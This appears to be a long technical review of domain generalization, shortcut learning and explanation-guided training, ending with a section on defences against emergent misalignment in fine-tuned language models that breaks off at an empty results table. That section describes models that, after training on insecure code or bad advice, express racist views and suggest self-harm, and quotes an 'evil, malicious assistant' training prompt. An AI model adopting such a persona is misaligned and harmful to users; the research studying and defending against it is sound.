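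A network that memorises a wrong label has to use some peculiarity of that image, since the real evidence points to another answer. It ends up with small weights on many irrelevant features, and each of them does little damage on familiar data. Sanyal and colleagues prove for a linear classifier that a shift can make these small weights add up. Let $k$ be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $\gamma$ be the average push of the shift against those weights, $\sigma$ its random spread and $C$ the classifier's highest positive score. If $k\tau\gamma \ge C$, an example with a positive score gets a negative one after the shift with a probability of at least

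$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(k\tau\gamma - C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With weights of 0.1, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, this is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100, because the systematic push grows in proportion to $k$ while the random part grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. More data from the same source need not help, because if the rate of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, adding noisy data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

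Even when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on a whole test set, they can do worse on some of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets. They searched the test domain for the largest set of examples on which accuracy fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. To guard against a chance fit, they searched with some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

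For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Both can be true because the other images can outweigh the subset. If a better model loses one point on 77% of the images and gains ten on the other 23%, it gains about 1.5 points overall. Salaudeen and colleagues found a negative correlation in a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 online comments, but in only 250 of the 3,929 sketches in PACS. The small PACS subset supports the suspicion that the dataset contains little for special methods to correct.

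The correlation was close to zero for the hardest examples, so the subsets are not just made up of those. It is often unclear what the examples in a subset have in common. The X-ray subset had a higher proportion of patients with one class of lung-lining condition (68% compared with 61%), but automatically generated descriptions of the photographic subsets were inconsistent. The search shows that many models fail on the same examples, but it does not identify the feature that causes the failures, and a developer would need labelled test data to run it.

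### Does a rising line disqualify a benchmark?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that most of the leading datasets cannot test what researchers use them for. The cow example shows why. In training, background identifies the animal correctly 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. If background is still right 80% of the time in the new domain, a model that follows it scores 80%, while a model that has learned to ignore it and use shape scores 75%. The special method therefore loses to plain training even though it worked as intended.

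A dataset can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if using that feature does harm in the test domain. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that the feature's link to the label must reverse there or become much weaker, at which point the positive correlation between accuracy in the training and test domains disappears. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the patients at the test hospital also have tubes, the model passes the test even though it fails on the untreated patients who need it.

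The argument is sound for claims about spurious correlations, so plain training's win on a dataset with a rising line isn't evidence that the losing method failed to remove a shortcut. But an ecologist can still use WILDS to learn which model will work at the next camera, provided that camera resembles the test cameras, and a shortcut that keeps working there is an advantage.

Choosing benchmarks because accuracy on familiar and new data doesn't follow a line can mislead. The line is also missing for the tumour slides, where models that do equally well at familiar hospitals vary greatly in accuracy at the new one, and this could be due to chance in training as well as to a shortcut. A better test would state which feature changes and in which direction. *OoD Bench* (2022) took a step towards this by measuring two distinct kinds of shift and grouping datasets by the one that dominates. Methods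 that did well on one group showed limitations on the other, which averaging over all datasets would hide.

### GroupDRO on waterbirds

Special methods have beaten plain training by large margins on datasets with a known shortcut. The best-known example is the version of group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They tested it on Waterbirds, which they made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut.

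To use GroupDRO, a developer first names the suspected shortcut and labels every training example with it. Crossing two kinds of bird with two backgrounds gives four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Plain training minimizes the average loss, to which this group contributes about 1%. GroupDRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

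where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Training lowers the highest of the four average losses until another group becomes the worst, then works on that one. The trained model receives only the picture, so it needs no group labels in use.

This objective makes no difference if the network can memorise its training data, because once every training image has zero loss, the average and the maximum are both zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the training data, either with a very strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracies on Waterbirds in percent.

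| Training | Plain, average | GroupDRO, average | Plain, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

With early stopping, the two methods differ by 79 points on the worst group. That comparison is unfair to plain training because early stopping badly hurts its worst-group accuracy: a network that cannot fit all the data fails on the rare group first. A developer who cared about the worst group would have kept the standard settings. With each method at its best, worst-group accuracy is 86.0%, against 60.0% for plain training, a gain of 26 points. The same comparison on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender, gives 88.3% against 41.1%.

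These gains are many times larger than any average gain in DomainBed, and GroupDRO's average accuracy was only slightly lower than that of standard plain training, by 4.1 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 points on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues also found that the smallest group generalizes worst. With the strong penalty, its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. They therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is another setting to tune, so that training gives small groups more weight.

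### Balancing the groups

Much of this benefit does not require a new objective. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), a team that included two of IRM's inventors, compared special methods with plain training on data balanced by class or by group. They balanced the data either by discarding examples until all groups were the same size or by keeping every example and giving more weight to those from small groups. These baselines matched the best special methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune.

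Balancing works because it removes the shortcut from the data. When half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds stand in front of water, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it doesn't lower the training loss. Balancing Waterbirds by discarding examples would leave 56 images in each group, or 224 in all, less than 5% of the training set. A pretrained network can still learn from so few because it already has useful visual features.

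Reweighting keeps more data but has the same weakness as GroupDRO without regularization, since a loss of zero stays zero under any weights. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for discarding examples instead. It analyses a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends on the training examples closest to that boundary. If the data have heavy tails, so that extreme examples are fairly common, a large group supplies more of the extreme examples that can determine the boundary. Discarding examples from larger groups to equalise the group sizes then lowers the error on the worst group.

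Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed as DFR, needs balanced data only at the end. The developer trains the whole network as usual, then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on a small balanced set. This set has to determine only the last layer's weights, a tiny fraction of the total. The method can work if the ordinary network has learned to represent both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight in its answer. It cannot recover a feature that the network never learned.

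In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, DFR beat plain training even when it used balanced classes instead of group labels. Galstyan and colleagues suggest a similar approach based on their analysis of errors, which is to tune the classifier on top of rich features instead of forcing the features themselves to be invariant.

Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models and less for training them. A developer with group labels for a few hundred validation examples may therefore get much of the benefit without labelling the training set.

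### Comparisons on text and code

The same pattern holds for language models, at least for the small ones that researchers have tested this way. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GroupDRO on four tasks. It shows percent accuracy on the group or type of example that each benchmark singles out. The first row comes from Sagawa and colleagues and the others from Koh and colleagues.

| Task | What varies | Ordinary fine-tuning | GroupDRO |
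|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Is an online comment toxic? (CivilComments) | Demographic group mentioned | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| How many stars did a reviewer give? (Amazon) | Reviewer | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| What comes next in a program? (Py150) | Software project | 67.9 | 65.9 |

In MultiNLI, the shortcut came from the people who wrote the sentences. When asked to write a contradiction, they often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can guess "contradiction" whenever it finds such a word. The rarest group, sentences that contain one of these words but do follow from the other sentence, has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for a few passes through the data, as is normal for such models, and GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11.7 points. Average accuracy fell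 from 82.8% to 81.4%. A program can find the negation words, so labelling the groups takes almost no work. Increasing the weight penalty, which had worked well on images, did not help BERT.

On the comments, CORAL and IRM also beat ordinary fine-tuning, with worst-group accuracies of 65.6% and 66.3%. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority group. Showing more of these examples may therefore account for about ten of the 14 points GroupDRO gained. Even with GroupDRO, accuracy on the worst group was still 22 points below ordinary fine-tuning's average of 92.2%.

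On the Amazon reviews and the code, all three special methods did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Both datasets have domain labels, so labels alone are not enough for these methods to win. On MultiNLI, CivilComments, Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers knew before training which shortcut to expect, the shortcut was strong, and the training data included some examples where it failed. Nobody can name a comparable feature that separates one Amazon reviewer from another, and the test reviewers don't appear in the training data. The results on motor faults suggest there are other ways to get a gain, but the large, repeated gains have come where researchers could identify the shortcut and label at least a few exceptions.

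### Domains that the model has met before

Pretraining complicates all of these tests, since a model may already have been trained on data from the supposedly new domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* found signs of this leakage even with ImageNet pretraining. The signs were strongest for test domains that look like ImageNet and absent for domains that look very different from it.

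*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested the effect by controlling CLIP's pretraining data. It built two clean sets from LAION's web images, one of natural photographs and one of renditions, such as drawings. CLIP models trained on only one of these sets did about as badly on the other as models trained on ImageNet. CLIP's usual success across styles therefore seems to come largely from training on those styles. The experiment is stronger evidence than a search for duplicate images, because it changes the pretraining data and measures the result.

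Few researchers can pretrain a model again for every test. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for substitutes that take less compute. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet. The score averages how unfamiliar the images are and how much the class names differ from ImageNet's. The fine-tuned model did worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.756.

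The class names account for much of this relationship. The measure based on names alone had a correlation of −0.608 with performance, compared with −0.099 for the measure based on images alone. The result may therefore concern new categories at least as much as new visual domains. The score also measures distance from ImageNet, but a dataset far from ImageNet may still resemble something in CLIP's much larger pretraining data.

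Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it so that a second network could not distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images. Average accuracy on DomainNet's six domains was 42.2%, compared with 51.3% for a model that received only the ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the procedure did some general damage. A model that has unlearned sketches this way may also differ from one that never saw any. Existing methods for robust fine-tuning did much worse when they started from the altered model, which suggests that they depend on what the pretrained weights already contain.

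Invariance failed again in Son and colleagues' study, where forcing CLIP's features to be the same across domains gave worse results than standard fine-tuning, probably because it destroyed useful knowledge from pretraining. Their method, CLIP-DCA, encourages the network to represent the domain but keeps that information out of the final classification. It did better than existing methods on the more distant datasets and roughly matched them on the closer ones. It also trains on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, so a fair comparison with plain training would need to use the same images.

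One way to avoid contamination is to test on data that did not exist when the model was trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did this for forecasting, where developers now pretrain large models on many series of past measurements. It compared 13 forecasters on data from January 2026 onwards, after every pretrained model in the study had been released. The seven groups of series covered Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates.

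The pretrained models won on five of the seven groups. On electricity, a classical method called Theta ranked first, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from repeating earlier values. The largest gain over classical methods came on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model, TimesFM-3, had a 28% lower error. TimesFM's developers say page views make up most of its pretraining data. The lead is also partly due to the choice of baseline, since a small neural network trained on the same series had an error only 12% higher than TimesFM-3's.

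Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared two families of pretrained models on identical data to separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of the series. When all 13 forecasters were ranked on each series, TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks ahead of Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 ranks ahead elsewhere. With 1,500 series in one set and 754 in the other, the difference between these leads is very unlikely to be chance. It could still come from TimesFM's design being better suited to sudden bursts in page views, because the comparison relies on only one domain and two model families.

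Familiarity is the simpler explanation, though, and it doesn't require the model to have memorised the test data. A model trained on years of page views has learned their patterns, which were much the same in 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend holding out whole domains, chosen by comparing them with what developers disclose about their pretraining data. Several developers in their study disclose only a summary of that data, so outsiders cannot be sure which domains are new to those models.

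## Experiments that trained image models to attend to the right evidence

Group labels apply to whole images, but a person can also mark which parts of each image matter. Since 2017, several research teams have trained networks to base their answers on the marked parts, hoping that a model that used the right evidence would keep working when conditions changed. This work is a close precedent for interpretability-guided fine-tuning because it also uses a measurement of what the model relies on as a training signal.

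### Penalizing the wrong evidence

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) read a network through its input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. A person marks the irrelevant pixels, and training then penalizes large gradients there:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

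The first term is the ordinary loss over images $n$ and classes $k$, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.

The Decoy MNIST test adds a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Plain training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

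Validation images with the same telltale squares could not have shown that the penalty helped, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, a rule that needs no test data. They also point out that a mask of all ones makes the network less sensitive to every pixel, which can improve generalization by itself. A gain from a mask might therefore come from the penalty alone, regardless of which pixels were chosen.

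One of their experiments does show that the choice can matter. They made tiny images in which either of two rules gave the right class, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With plain training, the network always learned the corner rule, but penalizing the corners made it use the top-row rule instead. A general loss of sensitivity would not explain that switch.

A small gradient only guarantees that slight changes to a pixel have little effect, so the network may still react to a large change, such as a much darker square. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that methods that rely on small gradients need to smooth the model strongly, which hurts its performance. They propose training the model to withstand changes to the irrelevant regions instead.

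### When random regions worked as well

Other researchers applied the idea to visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Models often answer from the question alone. If most training questions about sports have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by saying "tennis" without using the photograph. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this shortcut by making answers occur at different rates in the training and test sets.

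Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both compute how strongly each region of the image influences the answer. HINT trains the model to rank the regions in the same order people do, and SCR penalizes the model when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with bad guidance. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so the model learned to favour irrelevant regions. They also trained two versions on random scores, one with fixed scores and one with scores redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

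| Guidance | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Bad guidance changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Any two versions of HINT were also both right or both wrong on at least 89.7% of the test questions, compared with 82% to 84% for each version and the plain model.

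Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization. They hypothesize that anything that stops the model from fitting the training answers closely also makes it rely less on guessing from the question. To test this, they replaced the guidance with a penalty that ignores the image regions and pulls the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave a test accuracy of 48.9%. On VQAv2, where the answer frequencies do not change, HINT and SCR each lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

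They also argue that a model that truly used the image would improve on both the training and the test data. This is less convincing than the evidence from the random regions, because giving up a shortcut that works in training lowers accuracy there, as it did for IRM on Colored MNIST.

A gain does not show that the explanation caused it unless a meaningless explanation fails to produce the same gain. If $a$ stands for test accuracy, the gain has two parts:

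$$a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{plain}} = (a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{meaningless}}) + (a_{\text{meaningless}} - a_{\text{plain}})$$

Training with fixed random regions reproduced 8.0 of HINT's 8.1-point gain, so only 0.1 points depended on what the explanation contained. Equal results from random guidance don't prove that good guidance is useless, but they mean the gain can't show whether the guidance helped.

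The problem also occurs in text models. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) reports that randomly corrupting the written explanations given to a model did not significantly change their effect. It attributes the explanations' benefit to the extra text that the model could tune.

### Better maps without better generalization

Guiding HINT with the relevant regions slightly improved the model's attention but not its accuracy. For 30% of its correct answers, the most influential region was among the three that people considered most relevant, a higher share than with bad guidance.

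*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) examined the relationship between saliency and generalization on chest X-rays. In one experiment, an enlarged heart was correlated with one hospital system in the training data and with the other in the test data. In another, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and this correlation also reversed in the test data. Training used masks to mark the image regions the networks should attend to.

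The table compares plain training with five ways of using the masks. "Masked" shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's activations for the original and shuffled images. The adversarial method works like DANN, with original and shuffled images as the two domains. GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues both penalize gradients outside the mask. AUC is the probability that the model scores a sick patient higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most influential pixels, divided by the total area they cover.

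| Training | Hospital, AUC | Hospital, overlap | View, AUC | View, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the second experiment, ActDiff generalized best even though its overlap was slightly lower than plain training's. GradMask had the highest overlap but did no better than chance. On artificial images, however, where the misleading clue was a box in a corner, overlap and AUC rose together. A mask can exclude a box more easily than a change of view, which alters the whole X-ray, including the area inside the mask.

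These results come from fairly small medical datasets with extreme shifts, and Viviano and colleagues caution against generalizing too far. The validation data also had the reversed link, so choosing settings on it was close to oracle selection. When pneumonia and view were not linked, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, so a hospital that used it as a precaution could have ended up with a worse model.

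### Guidance that beat its control

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) presented a method for visual question answering that passed the random-guidance test. The method trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone and to be uncertain when it receives only unimportant ones. It also penalizes gradients on the unimportant regions and rewards agreement between the model's gradients and human importance scores.

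On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, accuracy under changed answer frequencies was 36.8% with plain training, 43.8% with VisFIS, and 33.3% with random guidance. On two datasets of real photographs, VisFIS beat plain training by 3.1 and 2.5 points, and random guidance again did worse than plain training. Ying and colleagues selected models on validation data from the training distribution, so the gains did not depend on oracle selection.

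Random guidance is a weak baseline here because it can train the model to be uncertain even when the real evidence is visible. A stronger baseline is a model trained on images with randomly hidden regions, which needs no annotations and scored 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI. Hiding random regions therefore produced about 2.3 points of the seven-point gain without any explanations, which leaves about 4.7 to attribute to the annotations.

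HINT and SCR did not clearly beat the unguided baselines in the same tests. VisFIS had two advantages over them, in that it changes the model's input as well as penalizing gradients, and its terms worked better together than any did alone. CLEVR-XAI also provides exact masks for the relevant objects, but the smaller gains on photographs show that perfect masks are not essential.

Poor data may have hidden some of the value of the earlier methods. The models in these studies receive a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, and the detector makes mistakes. If it records a cow as a horse, a method cannot teach the model to use the cow. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30% of their training questions on GQA, one of the photographic datasets, had all the visual information needed to answer them. When they added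 the missing information during training and matched the guidance to the correct objects, VisFIS's advantage under changed answer frequencies grew from 0.9 to 3.3 points. On test questions with complete visual information, it grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

Less accurate guidance, which marked about twice as many objects as were relevant, produced 3.9 of those 6.3 points. This is evidence that the content of the guidance matters, though the comparison is with less accurate guidance, not random guidance. On VQA-HAT, whose questions require more common sense, the corrections did not consistently help.

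Relevant explanations have also helped more than irrelevant ones outside question answering. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), explanations helped agents that learned by trial and error when they matched the situation and the agents' own behaviour. Explanations unrelated to the situation did not help in any experiment.

Even when guidance works, checking whether a model uses the right evidence may not help predict where it will fail. Ying and colleagues measured, for example, whether models answered correctly from the important regions alone and ignored changes to the others. Accuracy on familiar data correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding these measures to the prediction lowered the correlation to 0.852. Explanations that matched human judgment were associated with correct answers only when they also reflected what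 the model was using.

### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods can produce masks automatically. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ask a language model to list the visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and use a segmentation model to find them. They then fine-tune a classifier to base its answers on the pixels in those parts. Fine-tuning on 1,500 images raised one vision transformer's accuracy from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard models get wrong. Using masks of whole objects instead raised it to 24.1%.

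Elisha and colleagues compare their method with the original model, other ways of guiding attention, and whole-object masks. They don't report results for random masks or for plain fine-tuning on the same 1,500 images, so it is unknown how much the concepts contribute. Their ablation gives reason to doubt that the concepts account for the whole gain. On ImageNet-A, the full method scored 24.1%, and removing the term that rewards attention to the concepts made no difference. Removing the term that discourages attention elsewhere lowered accuracy to 19.1%, and removing a term that reinforces whatever class the model already predicts lowered it to 18.0%.

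That last loss term uses no concepts, yet most of the gain disappeared without it. It may only prevent the other terms from damaging the classifier. A run with the same loss but mismatched masks could settle this. Classes absent from the fine-tuning data improved about as much as those included. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning, but a general effect of fine-tuning would also improve both groups.

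*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares training with accurate segmentation masks to training with rough regions derived from CLIP. The networks' attention overlapped the correct regions by 34% to 81% after training with the masks, and by 2% to 13% after training with the rough regions. Averaged over 18 combinations of network and dataset, training with the masks raised accuracy by 3.1 points over plain training, but by only 1.1 points over training with the rough regions. Much of the gain therefore seems not to require attention to the right place. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment does not measure generalization to new conditions.

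Masks also have to cover the right shortcuts. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports gains even with noisy annotations, but warns that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines altered images with feedback from a teacher, so nobody has to know the shortcut beforehand. It reports better results than alternative methods on five datasets.

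*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) did include a control with meaningless guidance. Knights fine-tuned a vision transformer on maps of where people look in photographs, and trained a second copy on the same maps assigned to the wrong photographs. The correct maps made the model's attention more human-like than the mismatched maps did. Accuracy stayed level on ImageNet, corrupted images and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. But the same approach lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

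The mismatched maps also concentrated the transformer's attention, about 28% as much as the correct maps did. Human gaze has regularities that hold across photographs, such as a preference for the centre, and a model can learn these from any set of maps. Shuffling the maps preserves these regularities and breaks only the link between each map and its picture, so it isolates the effect of the guidance's content better than random noise would. Random directions can serve as a similar control in language models.

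## Trials of interpretability-guided fine-tuning in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an extreme case, known as emergent misalignment, when they trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to write such code, but they also began to express racist and sexist views and to suggest self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences, and have found it in models with only half a billion weights.

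A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn either "give bad medical advice" or "be harmful", just as a model trained on pictures of cows in pastures could learn to recognise either the cow or the pasture. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the broader lesson easier to learn, because it takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. The paper also discusses two other explanations for why such a model becomes broadly harmful. Fine-tuning may erase some of its safety training, which would account for the slight misalignment that appears even after fine-tuning on harmless data. Or the bad examples may activate a direction inside the model that represents a malicious character. A developer who suspects erasure would mix ordinary examples into the training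 data, while one who suspects a malicious direction would intervene on that direction.

### Where a reading can enter training

Preventive steering acts on the activations while the model trains. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Kaczér and colleagues give the recipe for the trait "evil". The developer puts the same questions to the model twice, once with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asks for evil answers and once with one that asks for helpful answers. Another language model judges the answers, and the developer keeps only the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect. As in Grant and colleagues' method, the direction $e^l$ is the average activation at layer $l$ over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations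 $h^l$ at that layer:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l$$

The developer steers the model towards evil during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. A simplified example shows how this can leave the model less evil than ordinary fine-tuning would. Suppose that fitting the bad examples takes an "evil" level of 10 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 10. If steering supplies 8, the weights have to supply only 2, and the model is left at 2 when the steering stops. The method assumes that a single direction represents the trait, that it still does so as the weights change, and that the useful part of what the model learns does not depend on the same direction.

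Projection removes a direction $v$ instead of adding it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

A model trained under this operation cannot lower its loss by using $v$ at that layer. The developer has to assume that $v$ contains all of the unwanted concept and little else. If part of the concept lay outside $v$, the model could still learn it through the remaining directions. Projection can also act on the weights. Hsu and colleagues' Safe LoRA first fine-tunes the model, then projects the weight changes onto a direction associated with alignment. Kaczér and colleagues compared defences used during training, so their comparison does not cover Safe LoRA.

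Another option is to penalize any change in the activations, without naming a trait. LDIFS, a method that Mukhoti and colleagues developed to stop models forgetting concepts, minimizes

$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda \,\|x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\|_2^2$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $x_\theta$ and $x_{\theta_0}$ are the activations of the model in training and of the original model, taken at every fifth layer. This assumes that harmful changes in behaviour involve larger movements in activation space than useful ones do.

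*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports measurements that cast doubt on this assumption. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on several tasks and compared its activations before and after. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity at a late layer was 0.960, where 1 means no change in direction. When he used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model to convert the same activations into features, the similarity was only 0.557. Either fine-tuning changes many features while barely moving the activations, in which case a penalty on raw distance would hardly reflect the change, or the SAE exaggerates small movements.

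A developer can also use activations to choose the training data, for instance by dropping examples that push the model towards an unwanted trait. This assumes that the activations an example produces before training predict what the model will learn from it.

These methods usually interpret the model as it was before fine-tuning. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) criticizes this practice in a related method, which uses interpretability to choose which weights to train and freezes the rest. If the task is new to the model, the parts that will eventually perform it do not yet do so, and the developer may freeze weights that the model needs. The paper proposes fine-tuning briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and extrapolating from that small step to predict which parts will matter at the end of fine-tuning.

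### Preventive steering against simple rivals

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventive steering with methods that don't use the model's activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, separately on 5,400 examples from each of four datasets. One dataset contains insecure code, and the other three contain subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They asked each model 24 general questions (eight in three formats each), and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that scored below 50 for coherence counted as incoherent, and those that scored above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned.

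They also asked 30 held-back questions from the domain of the training data, where a high rate of misaligned answers counts as a success. This narrow misalignment represents any unusual behaviour a customer wants to teach a model, and a good defence should let the model learn that behaviour without it spreading to other domains.

Three of the rival methods are simple. A KL penalty works like LDIFS but on the model's output, penalizing next-token probabilities that differ from the original model's. Inoculation prompting changes only the system prompt during training, to "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The model can then learn to link the bad answers to that instruction, which is absent when people later use the model. Interleaving adds ordinary, well-behaved examples to the training data, here an extra 5% (about 270) drawn at random from a public dataset.

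Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way of choosing the examples to interleave. They score each candidate $d$ by how much harder it is to predict for misaligned models than for an aligned one:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token of the answer, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the mean of $L$ over several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very easy answers from dominating the ranking. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top candidates were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model's general answers less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues dropped any answer whose first ten words included one such as "sorry" or "cannot". The method uses only the models' output probabilities, not their activations.

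The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets, computed from their results. The second column of figures is the average of the four relative reductions, so each dataset counts equally.

| Training | General misalignment | Average reduction | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
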